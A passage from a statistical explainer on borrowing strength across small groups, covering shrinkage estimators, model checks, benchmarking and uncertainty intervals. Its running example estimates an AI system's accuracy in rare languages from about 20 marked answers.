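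The case for borrowing is stronger in larger trials, which provide more information. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups, such as age bands and regions. They measured the drug's effect with the hazard ratio, which is the rate of relapse or death in treated patients divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and lower is better. Over all subgroups, every shrinkage method had a smaller root mean squared error than separate estimates. Shrinkage reduced the error by about 25% to 43% when the drug worked equally well for everyone, and by about 8% to 13% when its effect varied most.

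In one scenario, the drug worked in the trial as a whole but had no effect in a subgroup containing 30% of the patients. The table gives the results, with errors on the log hazard ratio scale.

| | Separate estimates | Shrinkage methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error for the subgroup where the drug fails | 0.20 | 0.22 to 0.31 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals for that subgroup | 95% | 73% to 93% |
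| Trials in which that subgroup has the worst estimate | 51% | 63% to 67% |
| Typical error for whichever subgroup looks worst | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.27 |

Shrinkage made the estimates worse for the subgroup in which the drug had no effect. On average, it made the drug appear to reduce the rate of relapse or death there by about 9% to 21%. The error was smaller when Wolbers and colleagues fitted a separate model to each patient characteristic than when they fitted one model to all 25 subgroups. Yet shrinkage identified this subgroup more often than the unshrunk estimates did, because it moved the estimates for small subgroups that looked bad by chance toward the overall average.

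The last row of the table shows why many trial statisticians still want shrinkage. In a real trial nobody knows where the drug fails, and people focus on the subgroup with the worst result, which is often partly due to bad luck. The separate estimates overstated the worst-looking subgroup's hazard ratio by about a third on average, and shrinkage removed most of this exaggeration.

Wolbers and colleagues also applied the methods to a real trial of 1,202 patients with follicular lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The new treatment had a hazard ratio of 0.66 overall but 1.17 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.19) among low-risk patients, of whom only 40 relapsed or died. Shrinkage lowered the low-risk estimate to between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the model and the prior, which changed the apparent effect from harm to benefit. The true effect is unknown, and the direct evidence is too weak to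 rule out either harm or benefit.

These methods assume exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results, nobody has reason to expect a larger departure in one subgroup than in another. Wolbers and colleagues would not shrink the estimate for a subgroup defined, for example, by a biological marker directly linked to the drug's target. The assumption also fails for the small hospitals, because their size alone was a reason to expect more deaths. It fails for rare languages too if the regression has no feature for the amount of training text.

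### One fixed group or a model of many groups

Shrinkage gave a worse estimate for the subgroup where the drug really failed and a better one for the subgroup that merely looked worst. Survey statisticians disagree about which comparison should count. Pfeffermann explains that a design-based statistician treats the true value in each area as fixed and judges an estimator by how it performs over all the samples that could have been drawn. A model-based statistician usually takes the sample as given and judges the estimate under a model of how the areas vary.

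The language in the earlier example has a predicted accuracy of 75% and a true accuracy of 55%. If the tester repeatedly draws 20 new questions, the direct estimate averages 55% and the combined estimate averages 70%. The combined estimate therefore has a design-based bias of 15 points, which would be the same each year if the test were repeated annually. But among all languages with a predicted accuracy of 75% in which the system got 12 out of 20, true accuracy averages 71% if the model is right, so the direct estimate of 60% is 11 points too low on average. Both calculations are correct, because the first averages over different sets of questions for one language and the second averages over different languages with the same score.

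The choice also affects the error that a tester reports. Datta and Ghosh derive the expected squared error for a single area by averaging over the model. When all areas have the same sampling variance, their formula depends on D, A, the number of areas and the area's features, but not on how far the area is from its prediction. In the running example, the formula gives a typical error of 5.5 points for any language with 20 questions, but the typical error is about 15 points for a language 20 points from its prediction.

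Model-based statisticians can reply that nobody knows this distance in advance, and that an unbiased estimate is of little use if it is typically off by 11 points. Design-based statisticians can still draw on the other groups by using a regression to adjust the direct estimate for question difficulty, as in the earlier correction from 60% to 66%. Pfeffermann calls this the survey regression estimator, and it is approximately unbiased even if the regression is wrong. But its variance still depends on the group's own sample size, so with 20 answers it stays large unless the features predict individual answers well.

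The dispute is about groups that are unusual for reasons nobody has identified. A model that leaves out a known link between size and quality fails by both standards, because its estimates for small groups are wrong on average even across the groups it is supposed to describe. Medicare could therefore have added volume to its model without taking a side in the dispute.

### Fairness to a minority group

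Shrinkage can hurt speakers of a rare language by pulling their result toward the majority's, but direct estimates can hurt them too, because they are more exposed to chance error. A system with a true accuracy of 75% falls short of the health service's 70% requirement on 21% of tests with 20 questions and on about 1% of tests with 400. Speakers of the rare language would therefore lose access to a good system far more often than the majority would, only because the tester had less data for their language.

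Shrinkage reduces that disadvantage for minorities whose results are close to their predictions. But it harms any minority that the system serves unusually badly, because the estimate understates the problem. A smaller total error over all groups does not help the people in that minority. For a minority that the system serves unusually well, the estimate understates how good the service is, much as a good small hospital can get a poor rating because of its peers.

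How much this matters depends on what the estimate is for. Ash and colleagues recall a dispute in the 1980s over correcting the US census for people it had missed. Eugene Ericksen and Joseph Kadane proposed a regression to smooth the corrections for places with little or no data of their own. David Freedman and William Navidi objected to smoothing across state boundaries when the results could move seats in Congress from one state to another. Similar methods for estimating income and poverty have caused little controversy, even though the government uses them to distribute billions of dollars in school aid.

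Someone dividing a budget for new training data among 200 languages can reasonably aim for the smallest average error, much like the officials who distribute school aid. A health service deciding whether speakers of one language should rely on the system for medical advice has a stronger reason to look at the system's 20 answers in that language on their own, even if 20 answers are too few to decide the question.

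## Checking the model and limiting how much it borrows

Shrinkage makes an estimate worse when a group lies too far from the model's prediction, and 20 answers are too few to measure that distance for one language. But some faults in the model produce a pattern across many languages, so a tester should look for such patterns before trusting any single estimate.

### Residuals

A standardised residual is the gap between a group's score and its prediction, divided by the size of gap the model expects:

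rᵢ = (yᵢ − xᵢ′β) / √(A + Dᵢ)

If the model is right, the residuals average about zero, have a standard deviation of about one, and lie beyond ±2 for about one group in 20. The tester plots them against the number of questions in each language, and again against the amount of text available online. A slope in either plot means that feature is missing from the regression or used wrongly. If the small groups scatter too widely, D is probably too small, perhaps because several questions share a document. If the large groups scatter too widely, A is probably too small, because chance error explains little of their gaps from the regression's predictions.

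The residuals for the ten rare languages in the earlier example average −1.6. The average of ten residuals should lie within about 0.6 of zero, so these are clearly too low as a group.

The plot is much less useful for finding a single language whose accuracy is well below the prediction. For a language with five questions and a true accuracy 20 points below the prediction, the expected residual is only about −0.9.

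### Leaving out whole groups

The next check is to leave out one language at a time, refit the model to the others, and compare its prediction with the left-out language's score, much as Kim did with survey cells. This tests the regression but not the weight w, which isn't used when a language has no answers.

People still use this check, which leaves out one area at a time, to choose between models that shrink estimates by different amounts, but it can pick the wrong one. In *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, Dong and Li (2026) built an artificial population of Zambian women with known literacy rates in ten provinces and drew 50 surveys from it. They compared a sensible model with one whose prior forced the provinces to be nearly equal. The second model had larger errors, yet leaving out one province at a time favoured it in all 50 surveys. This happens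 because removing a province's data worsens a good model's estimate for that province much more than the estimate of a model that barely uses those data.

So this check is right only for estimates of groups with no data, and even there the tester can leave out only languages that somebody managed to test. When Dong and Li repeated their simulation with 115 districts, between 16 and 26 districts had no data in each survey, and they could not score those. If a system fails only in languages that nobody has tested, no check on the tested ones will reveal it. Leaving out all the languages with the least online text at once is a harder test than leaving them out one at a time, because the regression then has to extrapolate, but the result still may not hold for a language with less text than any of them.

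### Comparing with an outside count

Survey statisticians trust a comparison with a census most, because a census counts everyone and so has almost no sampling error, but they can rarely make that comparison. Kawano, Parker and Li (2026), in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, note that censuses cover few variables, go out of date and are often missing in poorer countries.

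A tester of AI systems can create a rough substitute by choosing a few of the small languages at random and having people mark 400 answers in each. At 60% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the model's estimated typical error is 5.5 points but audits of three languages find errors of 15 points in all three, the estimate is not believable. Three good results would be weaker evidence, because the model could still be badly wrong about one language in ten and the audit would probably miss it.

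An easier check is to compare the weighted average of all the estimates with a reliable overall figure. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but agreement is little evidence that the individual estimates are accurate, because a tester who gave every language the overall average would match the overall figure perfectly.

### Cross-validation with held-out answers

Without an outside count, the model can be checked only against the direct estimates, which are unreliable for the smallest groups. Suppose the system's true accuracy in a language is 72% but it scores 60%. Judged against that score, an estimate of 71% looks 11 points wrong and an estimate of 60% looks perfect. Dong and Li call this kind of check double-dipping, and it favours the model that follows the chance errors most closely.

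Holding back some of the answers helps, but the held-back score is even noisier. If the tester divides 20 answers into five parts of four, each part's score has a standard error of about 24 points. The squared gap between an estimate and such a score averages about 0.06 even if the estimate is exactly right. A typical error of 5.5 points in the estimate adds only 0.003.

Dong and Li designed their cross-validation to deal with this noise in surveys that sample clusters of households. They divide the households within each cluster into, say, five parts, so that every part contains every cluster. They fit the model to four parts, compute direct estimates from the fifth, and rotate. For each area, the score is

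average squared gap − v + 2c

where v is the variance of the held-out direct estimates across the five parts, and c is their covariance with the model's estimates. The covariance matters because the two sides share one pool of households. When the literate women happen to land in the held-out part, fewer remain in the other four, which widens the gap artificially. For an AI test, the equivalent is to divide the questions within each document.

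One error remains that no division of the data can remove. If all 20 questions happened to be hard, the held-out ones are hard too, and they seem to confirm the low score. Dong and Li cannot estimate this error from a single sample, but they derive an approximate limit on how much it can distort a comparison between two models:

t = 2√(2 × V × (V₁ + V₂))

V is the variance of the direct estimate, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two models' estimates. If the scores differ by less than t, the comparison is inconclusive. In the running example, V is 0.012 and a reasonable value for V₁ and V₂ is 0.003, so t is 0.024. This is twice the mean squared error of the raw score, so for a language with 20 answers, a comparison of two sensible models is almost always inconclusive. Adding more languages of the same size does not help, because the threshold for the overall comparison is an average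 of the individual thresholds.

The method catches gross mistakes. In the simulated provinces, which had 1,500 sampled households each, it rejected the over-smoothed model in all 50 surveys, but it never distinguished the sensible household-level model from a Fay–Herriot model with similar errors. Dong and Li found the same pattern with the real 2024 survey of Zambia, but the results for individual provinces were more informative. In Lusaka and Copperbelt, the two provinces with the highest literacy, the Fay–Herriot model scored better because the household-level model had pulled both estimates too far down. A tester should therefore look at the scores group by group, at least for the larger groups.

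A tester who has only published scores cannot divide the answers. For this case, Kawano and colleagues use data thinning, which splits each score into two by adding random noise. An 80:20 split turns a score from 20 questions into two scores, one as noisy as a score from 16 questions and the other as noisy as a score from four. The two are independent if the original score is normally distributed and D is correct, so the method is unsuitable for a perfect score on ten questions. A small training share favours models that are too simple, while a large one makes the comparison noisy. Kawano and colleagues found no split that was best for every model.

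### Making the estimates add up

In survey statistics, unlike in AI, benchmarking means adjusting the estimates for groups so that they agree with a reliable figure for the whole. *A Computationally Efficient Approach to Fully Bayesian Benchmarking* (2022) distinguishes internal benchmarks, which come from the same survey, from external ones such as a census. One motive is political, since legislators often need to see that the estimates match the overall figure before they accept them, according to *Two-stage Benchmarking as Applied to Small Area Estimation* (2013).

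Suppose a health service has model estimates for three languages. An outside audit marked 2,000 conversations in these languages and found 76% of the answers right, but published no results by language. The model estimates average 80.4% when weighted by use. The simplest adjustment multiplies every estimate by the same ratio, here 76/80.4 = 0.945. *A Bayesian-Frequentist Integration Approach to Small Area Estimation* (Singh, 2016) describes this adjustment as a guard against departures from the model. The last two columns give two sets of true accuracies that would both produce the audit's 76%.

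| Language | Share of use | Model estimate | After benchmarking | Truth if the model is too high everywhere | Truth if it is wrong only for Hmong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 50% | 84% | 79.4% | 79% | 84% |
| Vietnamese | 30% | 78% | 73.7% | 74% | 78% |
| Hmong | 20% | 75% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 53% |
| All three | 100% | 80.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

We cannot tell from the total whether the model's estimates are too high everywhere or only for Hmong. If they are too high everywhere, perhaps because real questions are harder than test questions, benchmarking removes nearly all of the error. If only the Hmong estimate is too high, benchmarking makes two correct estimates wrong and leaves that one 18 points too high, still above the service's 70% requirement.

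The adjustment does not have to be proportional. Pfeffermann describes a version that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors while matching the total, and the tester can choose weights so that the most uncertain estimates change most. If the typical errors are 1.5 points for Spanish, 2.3 for Vietnamese and 5.5 for Hmong, the adjusted estimates are about 82%, 75% and 63%. These are much better than the proportionally adjusted estimates if the Hmong estimate caused the mismatch with the total, and worse if it did not.

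Pfeffermann notes that benchmarked estimates still vary less than the true values do, and describes a second constraint that spreads them out to match the estimated variation. Benchmarking also requires an accurate total. *Benchmarking Priors* (Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues, 2026) builds the total into the prior, so that both the estimates and their uncertainty intervals are consistent with it, but assumes that the total's error is negligible, whereas the audit's figure has a standard error of about one point. Once the tester has forced the estimates to match that figure, the match is no longer evidence that the model is right, so the comparison in the previous check has to come first.

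### Limiting the pull on unusual groups

In a Fay–Herriot model, estimates for groups with the same D move the same proportion of the way from the group's own score to its prediction, however large the gap. Efron and Morris proposed capping this movement, a method they called limited translation. The estimate moves towards the prediction as usual but stops when it is a set number of standard errors from the group's own score.

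For the 18 baseball players, they set the cap at 0.68 standard errors. The largest expected squared error for any one player fell from 4.60 times that of the raw average to 1.52 times, and they kept 80% of the reduction in total error. The cap raised Roberto Clemente's estimate from .290 to .351, close to his later .346. But it also lowered Thurman Munson's from .244 to .218, further from his later .316. Over all 18 players, the total squared error rose from 5.01 to about 5.8. A looser cap reduced it to about 4.5.

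A heavy-tailed distribution for the group effects vᵢ also reduces the pull on exceptional groups, but without a fixed limit. When A is 0.004, a departure of 40 points is practically impossible under the normal distribution, so the model attributes most of such a gap to chance. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, point out that raising A does not solve this, since it also weakens the shrinkage for ordinary groups. They tried two distributions that make exceptional groups more likely. With the double exponential, the pull towards the average levels off as the gap grows, much as it does under Efron and Morris's cap. With the Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails, the pull weakens once the gap is large enough and eventually almost vanishes.

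The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, which statisticians use in cancer trials with several small subgroups, makes the same idea explicit with a mixture. Each group has some probability of resembling the others and some probability of differing from them, in which case it gets its own wide prior. The data update these probabilities, and each group's estimate averages the two cases, weighted by the updated probabilities.

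The table applies these methods to two scores, with a prediction of 75%, A = 0.004 and D = 0.012. The Cauchy distribution has the same quartiles as the normal distribution it replaces. The mixture gives the language a 10% prior chance of being an outlier, in which case it typically differs from the prediction by 20 points. The last column shows the typical error, in percentage points, when the ordinary model is right and no limit is needed.

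| Method | 12 of 20 correct | 7 of 20 correct | Typical error if the ordinary model is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct estimate | 60% | 35% | 11.0 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 71% | 65% | 5.5 |
| Cap of 0.68 standard errors | 67% | 42% | 7.2 |
| Cauchy group effects | 70% | 44% | 6.1 |
| Mixture | 71% | 51% | 5.7 |

The cap loses the most accuracy when groups are alike, because it changes the estimates of about 43% of them. But it guarantees that, chance aside, no estimate is off by more than 0.68 standard errors. The mixture loses almost no accuracy, but it also responds least to unusual results. Under the mixture, the chance that the language stands apart is 9% after 12 correct answers, slightly lower than before the test, and 66% after 7. None of these methods can recognise a moderately unusual language from 20 answers.

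They also assume that an unusual score comes from an unusual group, when it may come from an unusual sample, such as one where two badly translated documents account for most of the wrong answers. Pfeffermann reviews a model in which either the group effect vᵢ or the sampling error eᵢ can have heavy tails. Heavy tails on vᵢ move the estimate towards the score, and heavy tails on eᵢ move it towards the prediction. He reports no clear way to choose between them. With only 20 answers, the tester can at least read the wrong ones for signs of a problem with the sample.

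### Dynamic borrowing in school tests

The methods so far set how much to borrow for each group, while the method Sinan Yavuz and David Kaplan present in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* sets it for each feature. They developed theirs because the main US school test does not publish an average for any group with fewer than 62 students. In some years this rule hid the results of American Indian and Alaska Native students in more than 40 states.

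In the standard model that Yavuz and Kaplan used for comparison, the effect of a feature such as family income is the same everywhere, and only the overall level differs between places. Their own model lets every coefficient vary between places and gives each its own variance. The more similar a coefficient is across places, the smaller its variance and the more the model borrows across places to estimate it. In an AI test, medical questions might be harder than everyday ones by about the same amount in every language, while the effect of a non-Latin script might vary widely.

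They first tested the method on an artificial student population, using ten states that resembled the national pattern and ten that did not. They drew 100 samples from each set and estimated average scores for racial groups with fewer than 62 sampled students. Scores have a standard deviation of about 40 points.

| | Standard model | Dynamic borrowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, similar states | 72% | 93% |
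| Coverage of 95% intervals, dissimilar states | 50% | 93% |
| Typical error, similar states | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| Typical error, dissimilar states | 8.4 | 13.5 |

Dynamic borrowing made the intervals far more reliable, but it roughly doubled the estimates' errors in the similar states and clearly increased them even in the dissimilar ones. Much of this came from groups with three students or fewer, whose typical error in the similar states was 24.5 points with dynamic borrowing and 8.4 with the standard model. For groups with more than 30 students, dynamic borrowing was slightly better in the dissimilar states (6.4 against 7.1) and worse in the similar ones (6.4 against 4.8). Yavuz and Kaplan also found no gain in precision over direct estimation in this simulation, so the method made the intervals more reliable largely by giving up the benefit of borrowing.

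It did better on real results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The data covered 571,251 students in 78 countries, with each country divided into native, first-generation immigrant and second-generation immigrant students, making 234 groups. Among countries with enough native and first-generation students to compare, the gap ranged from 96 points in the immigrants' favour to 91 points against them. A model with a single immigration effect could not fit that range. The effect of family background varied little between countries, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so each country's estimate of it borrowed heavily from the others. The immigration effects varied more, with standard deviations of 29 and 39 points.

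For the 32 groups with 30 students or fewer, the method's 95% intervals overlapped those of the direct estimates 97% of the time, against 34% for the standard model. The 97% is weak evidence of accuracy, because the two kinds of interval were on average 79 and 109 points wide, so they could overlap even if the estimates differed by about 90 points. The 34% is more informative, because it means the standard model usually failed a very easy test. Its intervals were only about 6 points wide, even for groups with a handful of students.

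Yavuz and Kaplan also fitted an ordinary hierarchical model in which all the coefficients could vary, and its results were nearly identical to those of the model with their special prior. With 78 countries, then, almost all the improvement came from letting the coefficients vary. Yavuz and Kaplan expect the prior to matter more with 10 or 20 groups, where the data provide less information about each variance.

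### When to borrow fully, partly or not at all

Borrowing fully, with the ordinary weight w, makes sense when the residual plots show no trend and nobody who knows the group can name a reason why it would differ from the model's prediction. It suits decisions about many groups at once, such as how to divide a budget.

Partial borrowing is better when the decision concerns one group, or when clearly more than one residual in 20 lies beyond ±2. A mixture is a sensible default because it loses little accuracy if the groups are alike. If a wrong estimate could do serious harm, the cap's guarantee is worth the greater loss of accuracy. When the outliers share a feature, such as a script, the tester should first let the effect of that feature vary between groups.

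A tester should not borrow when there is a known reason for a group to differ that no feature in the regression captures, or when the residuals of similar groups are all positive or all negative and the regression has not yet been repaired. Borrowing also helps little once a group has more than about nine times as many answers as the prediction is worth, because it then cuts the mean squared error by less than 10%. If the prediction is worth 60 answers, the threshold is 540. When a group has no answers and no similar group has been tested, not borrowing means publishing no figure until someone has marked some of the group's answers.

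The tester should settle all this before seeing the scores, because the choice of method can decide the result. For the language with 12 correct answers out of 20, the residual is an unremarkable −1.2. Its estimated accuracy is 71% with ordinary shrinkage and 67% with the cap, on opposite sides of the health service's 70% requirement. Choosing a method can't make up for having too few marked answers in that case, so the service needs more of them.

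## Uncertainty intervals for small groups

An estimate of 71% for the language with 12 correct answers out of 20 needs an interval around it before anyone can rely on it. If the tester knows A and the prediction exactly, the Fay–Herriot model gives a 95% interval of

estimate ± 1.96 × √(wD)

With w = 0.25 and D = 0.012, √(wD) is 5.5 percentage points, so the interval is 71% ± 11 points, or about 61% to 82%. The interval from the 20 answers alone is twice as wide, at 60% ± 21 points. However, the narrower interval treats A and the regression coefficients as known, when the tester only has estimates of them. Even with exact values, the 95% coverage would be an average across languages and might not hold for this one.

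### The cost of estimating A and the regression

Errors in the coefficients β shift the prediction, and errors in A give the direct estimate the wrong weight. In 1990, Prasad and Rao derived an approximation that splits the mean squared error into three parts, usually written g₁ + g₂ + g₃. The first is wD, the second comes from errors in β, and the third from errors in A. When all m groups have the same D, Datta and Ghosh give the formula

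wD + (1 − w)D × h + 2(1 − w)D(1 − h)/(m − p)

Here p is the number of coefficients, and h measures how unusual the group's features are and averages p/m across groups. For 40 languages, two coefficients and average features, the three parts are 0.0030, 0.00045 and 0.00045, so the typical error is 6.2 points instead of 5.5. With 15 languages, it is 7.3 points.

The tester has to calculate these parts from the estimated A, which adds another error. As A grows, wD rises quickly at first and then levels off, so underestimating A lowers wD by more than overestimating A raises it. Suppose the true A is 0.004 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.007. The calculated wD is then 0.0009 or 0.0044, which average 0.0027 instead of the correct 0.0030. The average shortfall is about g₃, so the Prasad–Rao correction adds g₃ twice. In the running example, this gives a typical error of 6.6 points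 and an interval of 71% ± 13 points.

The correction can be much larger than that. Datta and Ghosh estimated the 1979 median income of four-person families in 15 southeastern US states. When they gave every state the same sampling variance, each direct estimate had a standard error of about $1,470. For Delaware, treating the estimated A as exact gives a typical error of about $540. The Prasad–Rao formula gives about $910, and a full Bayesian calculation gives about $970.

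The correction works poorly when the estimate of A is zero, which happens about one time in eight in the running example. The plug-in interval then has no width, so its average coverage cannot exceed about 88%. The Prasad–Rao interval is ± 8 points, which is still narrower than the interval for a tester who knows A.

A parametric bootstrap replaces the algebra with simulation. The tester draws artificial true accuracies and scores from the fitted model, refits the model to the artificial scores, and records how far each new estimate is from the artificial truth, divided by its calculated typical error. After a thousand or more repetitions, the tester might find that 95% of these ratios lie within ±2.4, and would then use 2.4 instead of 1.96. The simulation accounts for the errors in A and β together and doesn't assume that the ratios follow a bell curve. But zero estimates of A are a problem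 here too, because they make the ratios infinite. If more than 5% of the refits give zero, the interval is also infinite. This is a good reason to use an estimator of A that is always positive.

A full Bayesian model averages over the plausible values of A, so it needs no separate correction. Its intervals also widen as the group's own score gets further from the prediction, because the weight given to each then matters more. With Datta and Ghosh's approximation for a uniform prior on A, the running example has a margin of about 11 points for a language that scores exactly the predicted 75%, 13 points for one that scores 60%, and 18 points for one that scores 35%. The Prasad–Rao margin is the same for all three. Datta and Ghosh report that the US Census Bureau uses the Bayesian measure for its income and poverty estimates.

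The two schools also mean different things by 95%. An empirical Bayes interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions in which both the true values and the scores are redrawn. A Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the observed scores and the prior. Sen, Hirose and Lahiri (2025), in *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation*, looked for a prior on A under which one interval satisfies both definitions, approximately and on average over datasets. When every group has the same D, that prior is proportional to A/(A + D), so it gives little weight to values of A near zero.

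Two recent empirical Bayes intervals have a coverage error that shrinks in proportion to 1/m^1.5, where m is the number of groups. For the older interval that David Cox proposed in 1975, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. Doubling the number of groups therefore cuts the error by about 65% for the newer intervals and 50% for the older one.

In one of their simulations, the noisiest groups had a D three times as large as A, the same ratio as in the running example. With 15 groups, the two intervals covered the truth 91.3% and 96.0% of the time in these noisiest groups, with average widths of 3.9 and 4.4. With 30 groups, coverage was 93.2% and 94.9%, and the widths were 3.6 and 3.8. The interval with A and β known would have a width of 3.4, and the direct interval 6.8. Even with 15 groups, borrowing made the intervals at least a third narrower than the direct interval, and with 30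 groups, most of the extra width from estimating A was gone.

These results rely on approximations meant for large numbers of groups, and 40 can be too few. Sen and colleagues give a formula for the average probability that their interval contains the truth under a uniform prior. In the running example, the formula gives a value slightly above 100%.

### Average coverage and coverage for one group

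Suppose the tester knows A and the prediction, and the true accuracy in this language is 55%, 20 points below the predicted 75%. Over repeated tests, the combined estimate averages 70%, which is 15 points too high, with a standard deviation of only w√D = 2.7 points. The interval extends 10.7 points on either side of the estimate, so it contains 55% only when the estimate falls at least 4.3 points (1.56 standard deviations) below its average, which happens about 6% of the time.

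Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, give the general formula. For a group at distance d from its prediction, the coverage is

Φ(d√D/A + 1.96√(1 + D/A)) − Φ(d√D/A − 1.96√(1 + D/A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the running example, coverage is over 99.9% for a language exactly at its prediction, drops below 95% at a distance of about 8 points, and is 88% at 10 points and 43% at 15. If the model is right, about one language in five is more than 8 points from its prediction, and coverage averaged over all languages is 95%.

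So the interval covers nearly every ordinary language and misses most of the unusual ones. That is a problem for people who want to use the intervals to find unusual groups. Burris and Hoff illustrate this with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Public health officials most need to identify the counties with very high levels, but the intervals tend to miss those counties.

Average coverage also hides poor coverage in a small number of groups. In the earlier example, ten rare languages have a true accuracy of 65%, but the tester shrinks their estimates towards 85%. Each language's interval then covers the true value about 7% of the time. Among 200 languages, those ten would lower average coverage by only about four points.

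### Protecting the average

The average coverage of 95% depends on the true accuracies being normally distributed around their predictions. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) calculates that if they aren't, the average coverage of a nominal 95% interval can fall to 74% when w is close to zero. As a rule of thumb, the loss is less than 5 percentage points if w is at least 0.3.

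In the running example, w is 0.25 and the lowest possible average coverage is about 89%. This occurs when about one language in seven is 17 points from its prediction and the rest are at theirs. The variance A is still 0.004, so it does not reveal the problem. The interval almost always covers the languages at their predictions, but it misses those 17 points away about three times in four.

Their robust interval has the same centre but a larger multiplier, which keeps average coverage at 95% for every possible distribution of true values with the estimated variance. In the running example, this widens the interval from ± 11 to ± 17 points. That is wider than necessary if the true values are close to normally distributed, so their recommended version also estimates the kurtosis, which measures how often extreme departures occur. When the kurtosis matches a normal distribution and w is at least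 0.1, the robust interval is at most 11.4% wider than the ordinary one, which would make it about ± 12 points here.

Armstrong and colleagues tested their intervals in 24 simulated settings. With 100 groups and 20 normally distributed measurements in each, the lowest average coverage in any setting was 93% for the robust interval and 80% for the ordinary one. They also estimated how growing up in different parts of the US affects later income. In that study, the robust intervals were 12% to 25% as long as the unshrunk ones, because the direct estimates were so noisy that nearly all the weight went to the predictions.

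The guarantee is for average coverage across all groups, but the tester can extend it by adding features to the regression. If script is one of the features, average coverage should also hold separately among the languages that use each script. This assumes that departures from the predictions have the same spread whatever the features and sample size, which is doubtful if small languages also tend to depart further from their predictions. Armstrong and colleagues offer a version that estimates the spread separately for different kinds of group. They also have a modified method for groups that the tester picks out by their results, such as the ten lowest-scoring languages, because the basic guarantee doesn't hold for them.

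None of this guarantees good coverage for a particular unusual language. When the true accuracy is 20 points below the prediction, the ± 17 interval covers it about 73% of the time and the ± 12 interval at most about 14%. Armstrong and colleagues accept this, arguing that anyone who shrinks estimates has already chosen good average performance over protection for each group, and should judge the intervals by the same standard. That standard suits the health service less well, for both estimates and intervals, because the service is deciding about one language.

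### Keeping coverage for every group

Burris and Hoff found a way to use data from other groups without losing coverage in any group. A 95% confidence interval consists of all the candidate true values that a test at the 5% level would not reject. The usual test divides the 5% evenly, rejecting a candidate value if the observed score would be among the lowest or highest 2.5% of scores when that value is true. Any other division also gives 95% coverage, and the division can differ between candidate values as long as it does not depend on the group's own score.

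These intervals use the other groups' data to decide how to split the 5% error rate between low and high scores. Nearly all of the 5% goes to low scores for candidate values above the prediction, so the interval drops high candidates sooner, and nearly all goes to high scores for candidates below it. A one-sided 5% cutoff is 1.645 standard errors and a two-sided one is 1.96, so the interval can be up to 16% narrower when the score is reasonably close to the prediction.

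For 12 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 42% to 78%, narrower than the direct interval of 39% to 81%. When the score is far from the prediction, the interval is wider than the direct one. With 7 correct answers and the same D, it runs from 17% to 72%, a width of 55 points compared with 43 for the direct interval. It stretches upwards because the method makes candidate values near the prediction hard to reject.

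The table compares the methods, assuming scores are normally distributed and A and D are known. The robust interval is the version that uses only the variance.

| Method | Interval for 12 of 20 | Coverage at the prediction | Coverage 10 points away | Coverage 20 points away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 39% to 81% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Fay–Herriot | 61% to 82% | over 99.9% | 88% | 6% |
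| Robust | 55% to 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 73% |
| Burris and Hoff | 42% to 78% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Armstrong and colleagues cite 1961 results by John Pratt, which imply that an interval with 95% coverage in each group can be at most 15% shorter on average than the direct one when the sampling variance is known. In Burris and Hoff's simulations with 49 areas, their intervals were between 0.4% and 13.2% narrower than the direct ones. The reduction was smallest when the regression left out a relevant feature. In the most favourable setting, ordinary empirical Bayes intervals were 39% narrower than the direct ones, so about two thirds of that reduction came from giving up coverage for unusual areas.

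On real radon measurements from 196 Midwestern counties, the intervals were 23% to 26% narrower. Between 89% and 96% of the counties got a narrower interval, depending on the regression. The reduction can exceed Pratt's limit because Burris and Hoff had to estimate each county's variance from its own houses, so the cutoffs come from the t distribution, which has long tails when there are few measurements. With two houses, the one-sided cutoff is half the two-sided one, and with five it is 23% smaller.

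The guarantee holds only if the prediction and A come from the other groups alone, so a tester of AI systems has to refit the model once for each language. The scores must also be close to normally distributed. Burris and Hoff leave right-or-wrong data to future work. With 20 answers marked right or wrong, the coverage is only approximately 95%, and it can be far from 95% when nearly all the answers are right.

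### Conformal prediction

The intervals so far are for a group's average. Sometimes people need a range for the next case instead, such as the quality rating of the system's next translation. Conformal prediction produces such a range without assuming any particular distribution. It requires only exchangeability, which here means that the new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of cases.

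Suppose expert readers have rated three translations in a rare language at 60, 70 and 80 out of 100. To decide whether 95 belongs in the range for the next translation's rating, the tester adds it to the list and measures how far each of the four ratings is from their average of 76.25. The 95 is the furthest away, at 18.75 points, so the tester leaves it out of the range. If the tester adds 85 instead, it is not the furthest from the new average, so it stays in. Repeating this for every possible rating gives a range from 50 to 90.

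The next rating is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in distance, so it is the furthest one time in four and the range has 75% coverage. This holds for each language separately, whatever the distribution of ratings. But three ratings cannot give a useful 95% range. The tester can exclude a possible rating only if it would be the least typical of at least 20, so a 95% range needs at least 19 earlier ratings. With fewer, it includes every possible rating.

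The tester can measure distance from any centre, and Bersson and Hoff (2022), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas*, use one that draws on data from other groups. They fit a Fay–Herriot model to those groups and measure how plausible each value is under that model. In the simplest case, this is the same as adding the model's prediction to the average as some number of extra ratings.

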